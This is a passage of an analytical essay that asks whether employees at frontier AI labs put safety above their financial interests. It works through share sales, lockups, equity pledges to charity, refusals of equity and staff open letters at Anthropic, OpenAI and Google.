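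Ambition can also explain a departure, so it again helps to have a comparison group. Senior AI researchers often leave to start companies without any public dispute about safety. David Silver, who led some of DeepMind's most famous work on game-playing systems, left in 2026 to found a start-up now valued at $5.1 billion. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI. Former colleagues start companies together so often in this field that doing so would not by itself distinguish Anthropic's founders from these researchers. Former colleagues' memories of what the founders objected to at the time are better evidence that the founders were motivated by safety.

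Later moves have strongly favoured Anthropic. SignalFire reported an eight-to-one ratio between engineers moving from OpenAI to Anthropic and those moving the other way, and a ratio of nearly 11 to one for DeepMind. If those ratios compare raw numbers of moves, they partly reflect the companies' sizes. For example, if OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, the eight-to-one ratio would mean that an OpenAI engineer was only about 2.7 times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer.

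Anthropic's reputation for safety could explain why people move there, but so could its shares. Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving for several reasons, including cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Safety was not among the reasons they gave. Comparing safety researchers with other engineers leaving the same lab would be more informative. If Anthropic attracted a much larger share of the safety researchers than of the other engineers, pay alone would be a poor explanation, unless Anthropic also offered the safety researchers unusually good terms.

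Meta's hiring campaign in the summer of 2025 tested whether Anthropic's staff would stay when offered more money elsewhere. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally made offers to researchers at several labs, including Anthropic. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*, Dario Amodei refused to match the offers, saying it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He said employees were staying anyway.

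Turning down a very large offer is a costly signal only if the offer was worth more than what the employee would have left behind. Someone with $10 million in unvested Anthropic shares who expected the price to rise fivefold would have expected to give up $50 million by leaving, so an offer of $40 million would have been no temptation. The public also learned of the refusals from a chief executive with an interest in describing his staff as loyal. To judge the refusals, one would need to know how many people received offers, how each offer compared with the equity they would forfeit, and how many accepted. Even then, one couldn't distinguish employees who stayed for safety from those who preferred Anthropic's models or colleagues to Meta's.

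### Who is left afterwards

Departures can make a lab's staff look less worried even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 15 of the 30 people on a safety team are very worried about how the company is run. Over a year, 12 of them and 2 of the others leave. Only 3 of the remaining 16 are very worried, so the proportion has fallen from 50% to 19%. An outsider who surveyed the team before and after might conclude that the company had dealt with their concerns.

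The same effect applies to the November 2023 letter. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI nearly three years earlier, so the 770 people who could have signed did not include some of those most likely to have sided with a board that distrusted the company's leaders.

The views of people who stay may also change. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority's opinions and people's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view inside a company. He was therefore not surprised that labs conclude it would be good for humanity if they won the race to AGI. When the most worried people leave, newcomers may seldom hear the opposing arguments from a colleague they respect.

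Others keep their worries private. Several of the people who told Kahn about the Superalignment team's lack of chips insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote that the way the company had communicated about their firing had chilled its culture of open disagreement. Staff there who share their concerns now have more reason to leave for another job without explaining why, and anyone counting departures would then most likely record them as having moved for the pay.

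## Selling or keeping shares in tender offers and after the listing

Few employees ever resign in protest, but anyone with vested equity has to decide whether to sell it when they get the chance. In a tender offer, everyone eligible is offered the same price at the same time, which makes their choices easier to compare. The choice does not set safety against money directly, though, because an employee who sells $1 million of stock receives $1 million in cash and is no poorer, and the sale makes no AI model safer.

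### What a sale changes

Selling shares can reduce how much money an employee would lose by putting safety first later. In the earlier example, an employee with $10 million in vested shares argued for a pause that would cost them $3 million. If they had already sold half the shares, the pause would cost them only $1.5 million. Under the decision rule, they would then need to value the safety gain only half as much for the argument to be worth making.

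A sale makes much less difference to someone who is thinking of resigning, because nobody can sell unvested shares in a tender offer. An employee who would forfeit $1 million of unvested shares by leaving would still forfeit them after selling everything else. The cash may make that loss easier to bear, though, since the employee could use it to go a year without a salary or to pay a lawyer.

People may sell because they want to buy a house, think the shares are overpriced, or dislike profiting from work they distrust. Most financial advisers would tell anyone with 90% of their wealth in one company's shares to sell some, whatever the company does.

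Keeping shares is just as hard to interpret. An employee may expect the price to rise, or may be waiting for a lower tax rate. In the United States, someone who exercises options and sells at once generally pays ordinary income tax on the gain, but if they keep the shares for more than a year, any growth after exercise is usually taxed at a lower rate. Someone whose grant has already multiplied in value may also be attached to those gains and find it painful to miss the next rise.

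Staff can also be confident in the share price without being confident in the lab's safety. Someone who thinks a lab is reckless and very close to AGI might expect its shares to rise sharply and keep all of them.

### OpenAI's sale of October 2025

Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*, reported for Bloomberg that current and former OpenAI staff had sold about $6.6 billion of stock to investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank, though OpenAI had allowed them to sell more than $10 billion. A person familiar with the deal said the shortfall could mean that staff were confident in the business. Newsio (2025) reported that OpenAI had raised the limit to $10.3 billion from a target of $6 billion, so staff sold more than OpenAI had first planned.

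Only people who had held their shares for more than two years could take part in OpenAI's share sale. Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Reaped $6.6 Billion in Pre-IPO Stock Sale* reports that OpenAI raised the limit on how much each person could sell from $10 million to $30 million because outside investors wanted more stock. More than 600 people sold shares, and about 75 of them reached the limit.

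Those 75 people therefore sold about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. The other sellers averaged roughly $8 million each. Some of those who sold up to the cap may have wanted to sell more, which makes it harder to read the shortfall as a sign of confidence.

OpenAI never disclosed what share of eligible staff sold, and the unused third of the $10.3 billion limit doesn't reveal it. The limit applied to the sale as a whole, so a few very rich employees who held back could account for most of the unused amount. But the number of eligible people can be roughly estimated. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023, and anyone with shares more than two years old in October 2025 must have joined before then. Allowing for people who had already left with equity, perhaps 800 to 1,000 were eligible. If so, between 60% and 75% of them sold something, which is high participation even though a third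 of the dollar limit went unused.

Even the true percentage wouldn't measure how much of their stock people kept. An employee who sold $30 million of $31 million in shares has almost no stake left, while one who sold $30 million of $300 million still has 90% of theirs. Staff didn't keep all their unsold shares either. According to Particle.news, many moved remaining shares into charitable accounts called donor-advised funds.

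Staff had a good financial reason to keep their shares. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's previous large sale, in late 2024, valued the company at $157 billion. Someone who kept $1 million of stock at that valuation had about $3.2 million by October 2025, ignoring dilution (each share represents a smaller part of the company as the company issues more). An employee who had seen that gain might well have kept their shares in 2025 without considering safety.

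### Anthropic's sale of early 2026

On 4 February 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* reported that Anthropic was preparing to let some employees sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, the same valuation at which it was negotiating a funding round. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*, relaying a Bloomberg report, put the planned sale at $5 billion to $6 billion. Current and former employees needed at least a year's service to take part, a much looser rule than OpenAI's.

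Staff reportedly sold less than the $6 billion in shares that investors wanted to buy. This shortfall is a little more informative than OpenAI's because it is measured against buyers' demand, so some employees could probably have sold more and chose not to.

Anthropic has not disclosed what fraction of its eligible staff sold shares. If the total was $5 billion, 500 people may have sold $10 million each while most of the staff kept all their shares, or 2,500 people may have sold $2 million each, which could be nearly everyone eligible. Outsiders also don't know whether safety researchers sold a larger fraction of their stock than engineers or salespeople did, which would be the most useful comparison for judging priorities.

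Anthropic's staff had an even better financial reason to wait to sell than OpenAI's. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, cites Bloomberg figures showing that the company's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. Employees may have expected this growth before outsiders did. Garfinkle (2026), in *‘A pressure cooker ready to explode’*, writes that Anthropic gave investors 48 hours in late April to say how much stock they wanted in a new round, and that by May the reported valuation was around $900 billion.

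Even an employee far less sure of the future could expect to make more by holding. If they thought the price was equally likely to double or to halve, they would expect $1 million of stock to become $1.25 million on average. They might still sell, because a loss would hurt more than a gain would please them, but they could also choose to hold without having any view about safety.

### The listing and the value of waiting

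Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above its advertised range of $70 to $78, and trading began the next day. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reported that this price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive.

Calculating what an employee gained by not selling in the spring requires a share price from that time. Forge's *Anthropic IPO* lists $259.14 a share for the February funding round. The staff sale used the same valuation as that round, so its share price was probably the same or very close.

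The February price can't be compared directly with $83, because the company appears to have split its shares in between. A split replaces each share with several smaller ones without changing the value of a holder's stake. The May round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, or $589.01 a share, which implies about 1.64 billion shares. By the end of June, there were about 16.9 billion, according to the count used at the listing. The most likely explanation is a ten-for-one split plus some new shares. If so, the February price was $25.91 after adjusting for the split.

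| Date in 2026 | Price per share, adjusted for the split | Value of stock worth $1 million in February |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February, funding round | $25.91 | $1.00 million |
| 28 May, funding round | $58.90 | $2.27 million |
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $3.20 million |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $4.30 million |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $3.75 million |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $3.16 million |

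Before tax, an employee who had kept $1 million of stock was about $2.2 million better off at the offer price than a colleague who had sold it and held the cash. Comparing company valuations instead of share prices would overstate the gain. Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion to $1.5 trillion, which suggests that $1 million became $4.3 million, but part of the higher valuation belonged to the owners of the many new shares issued in the meantime.

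Most of that gain was still on paper, because staff could sell only a tenth of their stock on the first trading day. The employee who held on would do worse than the one who sold only if the price fell below about $26. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported that shares in Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, had fallen sharply in the six months since its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs.

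Anthropic's seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares at $83 in the offering, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Each sale was only about 1.4% of the $19.9 billion that each founder reportedly held, so a fall in the share price would cost them almost as much as if they had sold nothing. An employee who sells $2 million of a $4 million holding raises far less cash but halves their exposure to a fall in the price.

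Still, the first $280 million can pay for almost anything a person might want to buy, so personal comfort is no longer a reason for a founder to sacrifice safety. Other reasons, such as status, control of the company or plans to give the money away, could be as strong as before.

### Anthropic's lockups

Companies and their bankers use lockups because the sale of many shares at once can push the price down. In August 2026, Anthropic was considering longer lockups than usual while letting existing holders sell some stock in the offering, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. The final terms release shares in stages, according to Canelakes and MarketWatch.

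| Date | Shares that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff, consultants, officers and non-founder directors |
| 15 December 2026 and 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million more on each date |
| 19 January and 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million more on each date |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion more, with further releases after that |
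| Around 17 May 2027 (180 days), or sooner after first-quarter results | The rest for most holders |
| Around 18 November 2027 (365 days), or sooner after third-quarter results | The rest for founders, who may sell some at around 180 days |

The releases between December and February include Class N shares, which Anthropic says belong mainly to strategic business partners. The most important dates for staff are therefore in spring 2027, when many of them can first sell most of their stock.

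At the first day's closing price, the 315 million shares were worth about $31 billion, more than four times what OpenAI's staff sold in October 2025. MarketWatch pointed out that nobody could yet know how many of those allowed to sell had done so. Staff sales could have made up anywhere from none to more than a third of the 857 million shares traded that day. American law requires directors and senior executives to report their trades within days, but ordinary employees don't have to.

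Even a full count of sales on a release date would be hard to interpret, because employees can have reasons to sell however much they trust the company's safety work. An employee who expects thousands of colleagues to sell that week has a reason to sell before the price drops. Many may also have bills they have put off for years.

### Whether sales free people to act

If unsold shares discourage worried staff from leaving a lab or criticizing it publicly, both should become more common after tender offers and again when lockups end. But a lockup does not itself tie anyone to the job, because someone who resigns keeps their vested shares and can sell them on the same dates as colleagues who stay. Waiting for the lockup to end makes more sense for an employee who needs cash before giving up a salary, or who fears that their criticism will hurt the share price. One person's criticism is unlikely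 to move the price of a company worth $1.5 trillion, so if people do wait, the need for cash is probably the better explanation.

OpenAI's rules have given staff a more direct reason to stay until a tender offer. In the late 2024 sale, the cap was $10 million, but Fortune reported that former employees could be sure of selling only $2 million if too many people took part. An employee with $10 million in shares to sell who left a month before the sale risked being unable to sell $8 million of them in that sale. A rise in resignations after such a sale could therefore come from people who had been waiting to leave, whatever their reason.

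Tender offers can also encourage staff to stay. Ghaffary suggested that the October 2025 sale might help OpenAI persuade staff to turn down Meta's large offers, since equity is worth more to an employee who can sell some of it. Anyone who sells up to a $30 million cap and still has shares also has a reason to stay for the next sale, although former staff may be able to sell in it too.

The strongest evidence for the prediction comes from early 2024, when many of OpenAI's long-term safety researchers began to leave around the time of a share sale that Altman's dismissal had delayed. The sale may have given some of them enough money to leave. But the dismissal had also shaken their trust in the company, and the departures of Sutskever and Leike in May affected the team more obviously than a tender offer months earlier.

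Later cases fit the pattern less well. Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI five months after the October 2025 sale, but the company's Pentagon agreement explains her timing better. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, the month Bloomberg reported that the staff sale was still being arranged. He had worked there for two and a half years and appears to have met the condition for former employees, so he didn't need to stay for the sale. Jacob Coxon left ten weeks before the listing and had no Anthropic shares. Andrew Ho called OpenAI overvalued while he still held equity in it that he couldn't sell.

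The few people who made headlines are not enough to answer the question, because someone who sold quietly, felt free and took an unpaid year off would not be among them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published monthly departures from before and after a tender offer. By early December 2026, only about two weeks had passed since the listing, and most staff shares were still locked.

Anthropic's 2027 dates offer a better test because everyone knows them in advance. Researchers could count departures each month, starting before the 2026 results come out, and note which leavers criticise the company in public. For comparison, they would need the same data for several months before each release, and for a lab whose staff have no lockup, such as Google DeepMind.

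The test should examine who leaves and what they do next, as well as how many leave. If staff worried about safety had been waiting until they could sell their shares, resignations followed by criticism of the lab's safety work should rise faster than other resignations. Safety researchers should also leave at a higher rate than colleagues with similar amounts of newly sellable stock. If departures rise among all staff and most of those who leave start companies or take long holidays, the shares had been keeping people at work, but there is little sign that they had been keeping critics quiet.

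Small numbers limit what such a count could detect. If Anthropic loses about 7% of its 5,300 staff a year, roughly the rate that Zeki Data's figures imply for its researchers and engineers, about 31 people leave in an ordinary month. A jump to 62 after a release would be unmistakable. But a group of 200 safety researchers would lose only about one person a month at that rate, and a second departure could easily be chance. Over six months, a doubled rate would bring 14 departures instead of 7. If people decided independently, chance alone would produce 14 or more in only about one such period in 80.

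Individual records would allow a stronger test than totals. Anthropic knows how much each employee could sell on each date, how much they did sell, and what they would forfeit by leaving. It could give researchers those records without names, together with answers to a confidential survey taken before the first large release of shares. The researchers could then check whether employees who had said they were worried about safety became more likely to resign or speak out after selling, compared with equally worried colleagues who had little to sell.

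## Giving shares away or refusing them

Giving away or refusing shares makes an employee poorer, whereas selling them at the market price does not. Giving or refusing should therefore reveal more than selling does about what staff value besides money. At Anthropic, though, the company adds so many of its own shares to each gift that charities receive far more than the gift costs the employee.

### Anthropic's donation programme

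Anthropic's staff can pledge part of their equity to charity. The company then gives three matching shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer employees. Canelakes reported that about half of the staff take part.

The match is capped, according to an Anthropic employee who commented on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a November 2025 post by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Relatively early staff can have up to 50% of their equity matched at three to one, and later staff up to 25% at one to one. The match covers gifts to 501(c)(3) organisations, which are charities under American law and may not campaign for political candidates.

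Whether staff can withdraw a pledge depends on what they signed. One employee in the same discussion called their own pledge of half their equity legally binding. Many gifts will probably go through donor-advised funds. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic works with companies that run these funds. A donor can't take back what they put into such a fund, but can decide later which charities should receive it. The law sets no deadline for paying the money out.

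TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matching shares at $95 a share. The match would be $2.30 for each dollar pledged, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the three-to-one rate. If half of the 5,300 employees take part, the average pledge is almost $9 million, though a few early hires probably pledged much of the total.

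At the same price, the staff's options and restricted stock units were worth about $260 billion after subtracting the cost of exercising the options. The pledges come to less than a tenth of that. Even if the people who pledged held only half of this equity, they would have pledged about 18% of their holdings on average, which is below both caps. The percentage could be higher if TechCrunch left out pledges of unvested equity.

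Other shareholders pay for the match through dilution. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic included the expense in figures it showed prospective investors.

### What a pledged share costs its owner

Suppose an employee owns a share worth $100 that cost almost nothing, and pays tax at 30% on investment gains and 40% on income. Selling the share would leave the employee $70 after tax. If the employee gives it to charity instead, nobody pays tax on the gain, and the employee can deduct $100 from their taxable income, which saves $40. Giving the share away thus leaves the employee $30 worse off than selling it.

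US law limits how much of their income people can deduct each year for gifts of shares. Someone who gives away many times their annual income may never use most of the deduction, in which case the gift costs them close to $70.

| | No match | One-to-one match | Three-to-one match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity receives | $100 | $200 | $400 |
| Owner's cost per dollar received, with the full deduction | 30 cents | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
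| Owner's cost per dollar received, with no deduction | 70 cents | 35 cents | 17.5 cents |

Someone who pledges on the best terms has shown only that a dollar for the charity is worth more than 7.5 cents to them, which could be true of a person who cares mainly about their own wealth. Pledging beyond the cap is better evidence, because the match stops there and each dollar the charity receives costs the donor four times as much. The employee with the binding pledge expected to give away most of the other half too, on those terms.

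It would also be unfair to infer much about the half of staff who don't take part. Some have only just joined, and others may think political donations, which the match does not cover, would do more good.

### The founders' pledge and OpenAI's rules

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's share registration describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) adds that the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. A founder who backed out would be embarrassed but would not break a contract, whereas an employee who has made a binding pledge can no longer back out.

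If the founders keep their word, each will still have shares worth about $4 billion at the offer price. They will also keep control of the company, because a special share gives them a combined 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each founder could give away up to 98% of the Class A stock they had at the listing and still have a say over that share.

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei explained the pledge as a response to extreme concentration of wealth. That is a reason to give money away after earning it, and it has little to do with whether the company should earn less for the sake of safety.

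OpenAI staff waited much longer for a chance to donate. In November 2025 the company told current and former employees that those with eligible shares could give some to charity, according to Field's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (2025). HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) said this came about 18 months after staff first heard that a donation round was coming. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reported that staff then had only a short time to decide how much to give, while the company was advising them to consult tax or financial advisers.

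OpenAI had reportedly blamed the delay on its unusual structure, which it said required tight control over who owned its shares. Employees could still sell in a tender offer and donate the cash, but in the example above the charity would then get $70 instead of $100. Low giving by OpenAI's staff before November 2025 is therefore poor evidence of selfishness. Their frustration at the delay, and the gifts some made after the October 2025 sale, suggest that a number of them wanted to give.

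### Why donors still want the share price to rise

Large gifts show that a person has aims besides personal wealth, but not that safety comes first. A donor who has promised shares to a cause still wants those shares to be worth as much as possible.

The match makes this stronger. The employee in the earlier example, with $10 million in vested shares, would lose $3 million from a pause that cut the share price by 30%. If they have pledged half the shares with a three-to-one match, they keep $5 million and their charity is due $20 million. The pause would then cost them $1.5 million before tax and the charity $6 million. If they value a dollar for the charity at more than 25 cents of their own money, they have more to lose from the pause than before they pledged.

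This employee could oppose the pause for purely unselfish reasons. If the charity buys malaria nets, a lower share price means fewer nets and more deaths. A person may find that motive much harder to notice and resist than the desire for money of their own.

In the discussion of Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee who had pledged half their equity argued that company-wide decisions matter so much more to the world than anyone's personal wealth that an altruist should find it easy to put them first. This argument is convincing for a donor who is sure the pause would prevent a disaster, but less so when the benefit is uncertain but the charity would definitely lose money. The employee also argued that their own pledge hardly changed their incentives, because colleagues had promised far larger sums to similar causes. If so, anyone at Anthropic who shares those causes has a charitable reason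 to want a high share price, whether or not they have pledged anything.

Donors can keep their giving from depending on the share price by donating early to charities that sell the shares at once. But an employee who helped colleagues plan their gifts believed that many had instead used the proceeds of earlier sales to exercise more options, so that they could give more later if the price rose. Another commenter objected that time was running out, and that the money would be no use if the world ended before it was spent. Since the listing, lockups have also forced many people to wait until spring 2027 to give away most of their stock.

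### Where the gifts go

Nobody has published a breakdown of the causes Anthropic's staff support. Pollard found charities in global health, cash transfers and animal welfare preparing for donations. One was the Wild Animal Initiative, whose director had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder that also supports AI safety, raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expected much more money for such work.

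A breakdown of donations by cause would be useful evidence. An employee who believes AI may kill everyone within ten years, but gives only to causes that would take fifty years to produce benefits, does not seem to be acting on that belief. But an employee with the same belief who gives to malaria charities may think that AI safety already has enough money.

Gifts to AI safety raise a different problem, because some of the organisations that could receive them also assess Anthropic. For example, a group that tests AI models might spend $10 million a year and get $6 million of it from Anthropic's staff in shares. If the share price halved before the group sold them, it would lose $3 million. It could avoid this by selling the shares immediately, but it would still depend on the same people for next year's gift and might hesitate to publish a report that offended them. Limiting how much it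 accepts from the staff of any one lab would help with both problems, though the group might have to stay smaller.

The wealth of OpenAI's nonprofit parent already depends on one lab's shares. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that a coalition of critics wants the foundation to spread its investments in case AI valuations collapse. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, presents the link as an advantage, since the foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds. Effective altruist groups have reason to be wary after Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor, was jailed for fraud. The director of the Wild Animal Initiative told Pollard that they had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

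Charities that own Anthropic shares also gain less influence than other owners might. The matching shares belong to a class that generally carries no votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two agreements in the company's filings that irrevocably give Amodei the votes of shares held by two charities. Those charities benefit when the price rises but can't vote for more caution with those shares.

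### Refusing equity when the job is to judge risk

Judges don't hear cases about companies in which they own shares, however honest they are. In late 2025 Carlsmith was leaving Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. A commenter similarly argued to him that anyone taking such a job should first make sure they would not lose a huge sum if they concluded that further training or release was unsafe.

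Anthropic accepts this principle for some of the people who oversee it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove a majority of the company's directors, and Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". Researchers who judge whether a model is dangerous see the evidence before the trustees do, though they may have less formal power.

An Anthropic employee replied that owning equity hardly affected their decisions, and that they could not recall thinking about it when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. Someone else pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take this on trust, but thought that friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job distorted their views far more than the shares did. That may well be true, but it is a reason to guard against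 those pressures too, and equity is easier to remove than any of them.

Other commenters discussed how owning shares affects whether a warning is believed. Staff who own shares can tell colleagues that they too would lose from a pause, which may persuade people inside the company. Outsiders, many of whom suspect that talk of extinction is good for business, are more likely to believe someone without shares, such as Jacob Coxon, who had none in Anthropic.

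Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing equity would remove much of it. He still decided to accept the shares for now. He wanted money to donate, but also mentioned financial security, helping his family, perhaps having children, and being free to fund his own projects. He said he would keep reviewing the decision and might give up the equity later. His answer is probably candid, since mentioning only the donations would have been more flattering. It also shows that someone very worried about AI risk can still find this much money hard to turn down.

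Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He joined a policy think tank in 2024. In the comments on Karnofsky (2024), *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Adam Scholl suggested he might be among the people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he would try to turn equity into cash. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell all of it. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that nobody would think him impartial anyway while he was married to Anthropic's president. The argument about voting rights is much weaker since the listing, because the founders can now keep control while giving up nearly all their shares.

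No rank-and-file employee of Anthropic or OpenAI appears to have announced that they turned down equity and stayed in the job. The Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith's critic considered never taking possession of the shares, or irrevocably committing all of them to charity, but did neither. Their main reason for considering it was that the company would then have someone nobody could accuse of this bias. Others may have refused equity in private, but that can't reassure the public. The clearest known example is that of two investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund Coefficient Giving. A spokesperson said they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally.

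Refusal is rare partly because it means a large pay cut. Carlsmith raised the possibility of paying safety staff the same value in cash. He worried that if they earned less than colleagues who make models more capable, good researchers would choose capabilities work instead. Anthropic could probably afford the cash. Replacing $1 million of equity a year for each of 200 safety researchers would cost $200 million, or about 0.6% of its annual revenue at the rate it earned in the first half of 2026. Those researchers could still lose their salaries by annoying their managers, but they would no longer lose money if the share price fell.

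## Open letters and petitions that go against the employer's interest

Signing an open letter takes a minute and is a much smaller sacrifice than turning down equity, which may be worth millions. But hundreds of lab staff have signed letters and only a handful have resigned in protest, so signatures provide evidence about many more people. Since 2024, some of these letters have included demands that the signers' employers opposed or that could have cost the employers money.

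### How to grade a letter

A signature is better evidence that staff put safety first if the letter's demand would lower their employer's value. The November 2023 letter by OpenAI staff is weak evidence by this standard, because the signers demanded Altman's return, which protected the share price. It also matters whether the demand would bind competitors. A testing rule that applies to every lab may barely affect any lab's value, since no rival gets ahead, but a ban on the technology that investors are paying for would hurt a lab's shares even if every competitor had to obey it.

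One signature hardly affects the value of the signer's own shares, though. Suppose an employee has $10 million in vested equity, a ban would halve its value, and one more signature raises the chance of a ban by one in a million. The expected loss on that equity from signing is $5. The greater risk is that a manager resents the signature, or that the company dismisses the signer, who then forfeits unvested shares. If the employee puts the expected loss from these at $10,000, the decision rule implies that signing is worthwhile only if they value the ban at more than $10 billion. Employees who don't sign may therefore still care a great deal about safety. Those who sign anyway probably want to be on record, or hope that their name will encourage others.

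Public names matter because a current employee who signs by name takes a risk that an anonymous signer mostly avoids. A former employee has no job at the lab to lose.

Most letters ask someone else to act, but signers may promise to do something themselves, such as refusing to work on a project if the company goes ahead with it. The November 2023 signers, for example, threatened to quit.

### Support for California's SB 1047

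On 9 September 2024, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting SB 1047, the California AI safety bill then awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain. They said it was "feasible and appropriate" for labs to test for such severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards.

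The bill would also have protected employees who spoke up about risks, so the signers stood to gain from it. The Markup (2024) reported that legislators had strengthened those protections that summer, shortly after the "Right to Warn" letter.

Whether a signer was contradicting their employer depended on where they worked. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic supported it after hesitating over an earlier version. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation. The three signers Axios highlighted were Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google; Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic; and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal. None of them worked for a company that opposed the bill. OpenAI could no longer fire Leike, though he may still have owned equity in the company.

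Axios gave a single total of 120 signers for current and former staff at all the companies, so readers can calculate only an upper limit on the signature rate at any one company. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees by October 2024. If all 120 signers had been among them, the rate would have been 7%, but the true rate was certainly lower. The total also doesn't show how many people signed anonymously, or how the organisers checked who they were.

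Newsom vetoed the bill later that month, but in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) he credited it with having "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. He then set up a group of experts on frontier models. According to a California State Senate press release, the bill that followed, SB 53, turned labs' voluntary commitments into legal duties. The signers therefore got part of what they wanted about a year later, but legislators had many other reasons to try again.

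### Staff backing for Anthropic's limits on military use

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which Anthropic had refused to allow. Staff at Google and OpenAI responded on 26 February with an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to allow either use, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

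The number of signers grew quickly. The Decoder reported 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* later gave 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March. Diop's *Google and OpenAI Employees Sign Letter Backing Anthropic in Pentagon Standoff* reported that about half of the signers had given their names when the total was just over 450. The organisers said they had verified that every signer was a current employee, and so had a job to lose.

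At first, however, the OpenAI signers were not clearly opposing their employer. They wanted the company to "continue to refuse", which implied it was already refusing. The day after the letter came out, Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, as Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported. A source told Axios that OpenAI also wanted technical safeguards, such as keeping its models in the cloud rather than on weapons.

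Altman was already negotiating his own deal with the Pentagon at the time, according to an account in The Atlantic relayed by Hvylya. He announced it hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Any OpenAI employee who signed after that was objecting to something the chief executive had just done, which took more courage than signing the day before, when it meant agreeing with him. It would therefore help to know when each person signed.

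More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, demanding the same limits for Google's Gemini models, though Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. Fortune also reported that employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a court brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic's legal challenge. The brief is better evidence than the letter in one respect, because a victory for Anthropic would help a direct competitor of the signers' employers.

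It is uncertain how much money the demand would have cost the companies. Refusing would have meant giving up military revenue, but if both companies had refused, neither would have lost business to the other. Anthropic's own refusal cost it contracts but also seems to have attracted customers.

Neither company did quite what the signers wanted. OpenAI said that its agreement ruled out both uses, though Caitlin Kalinowski, its head of hardware and robotics, resigned over it. If Alex Turner is right that Google's agreement restricted neither use, Google moved further from the signers' demand than OpenAI did, even though it had about six times as many signers.

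### The call to ban superintelligence

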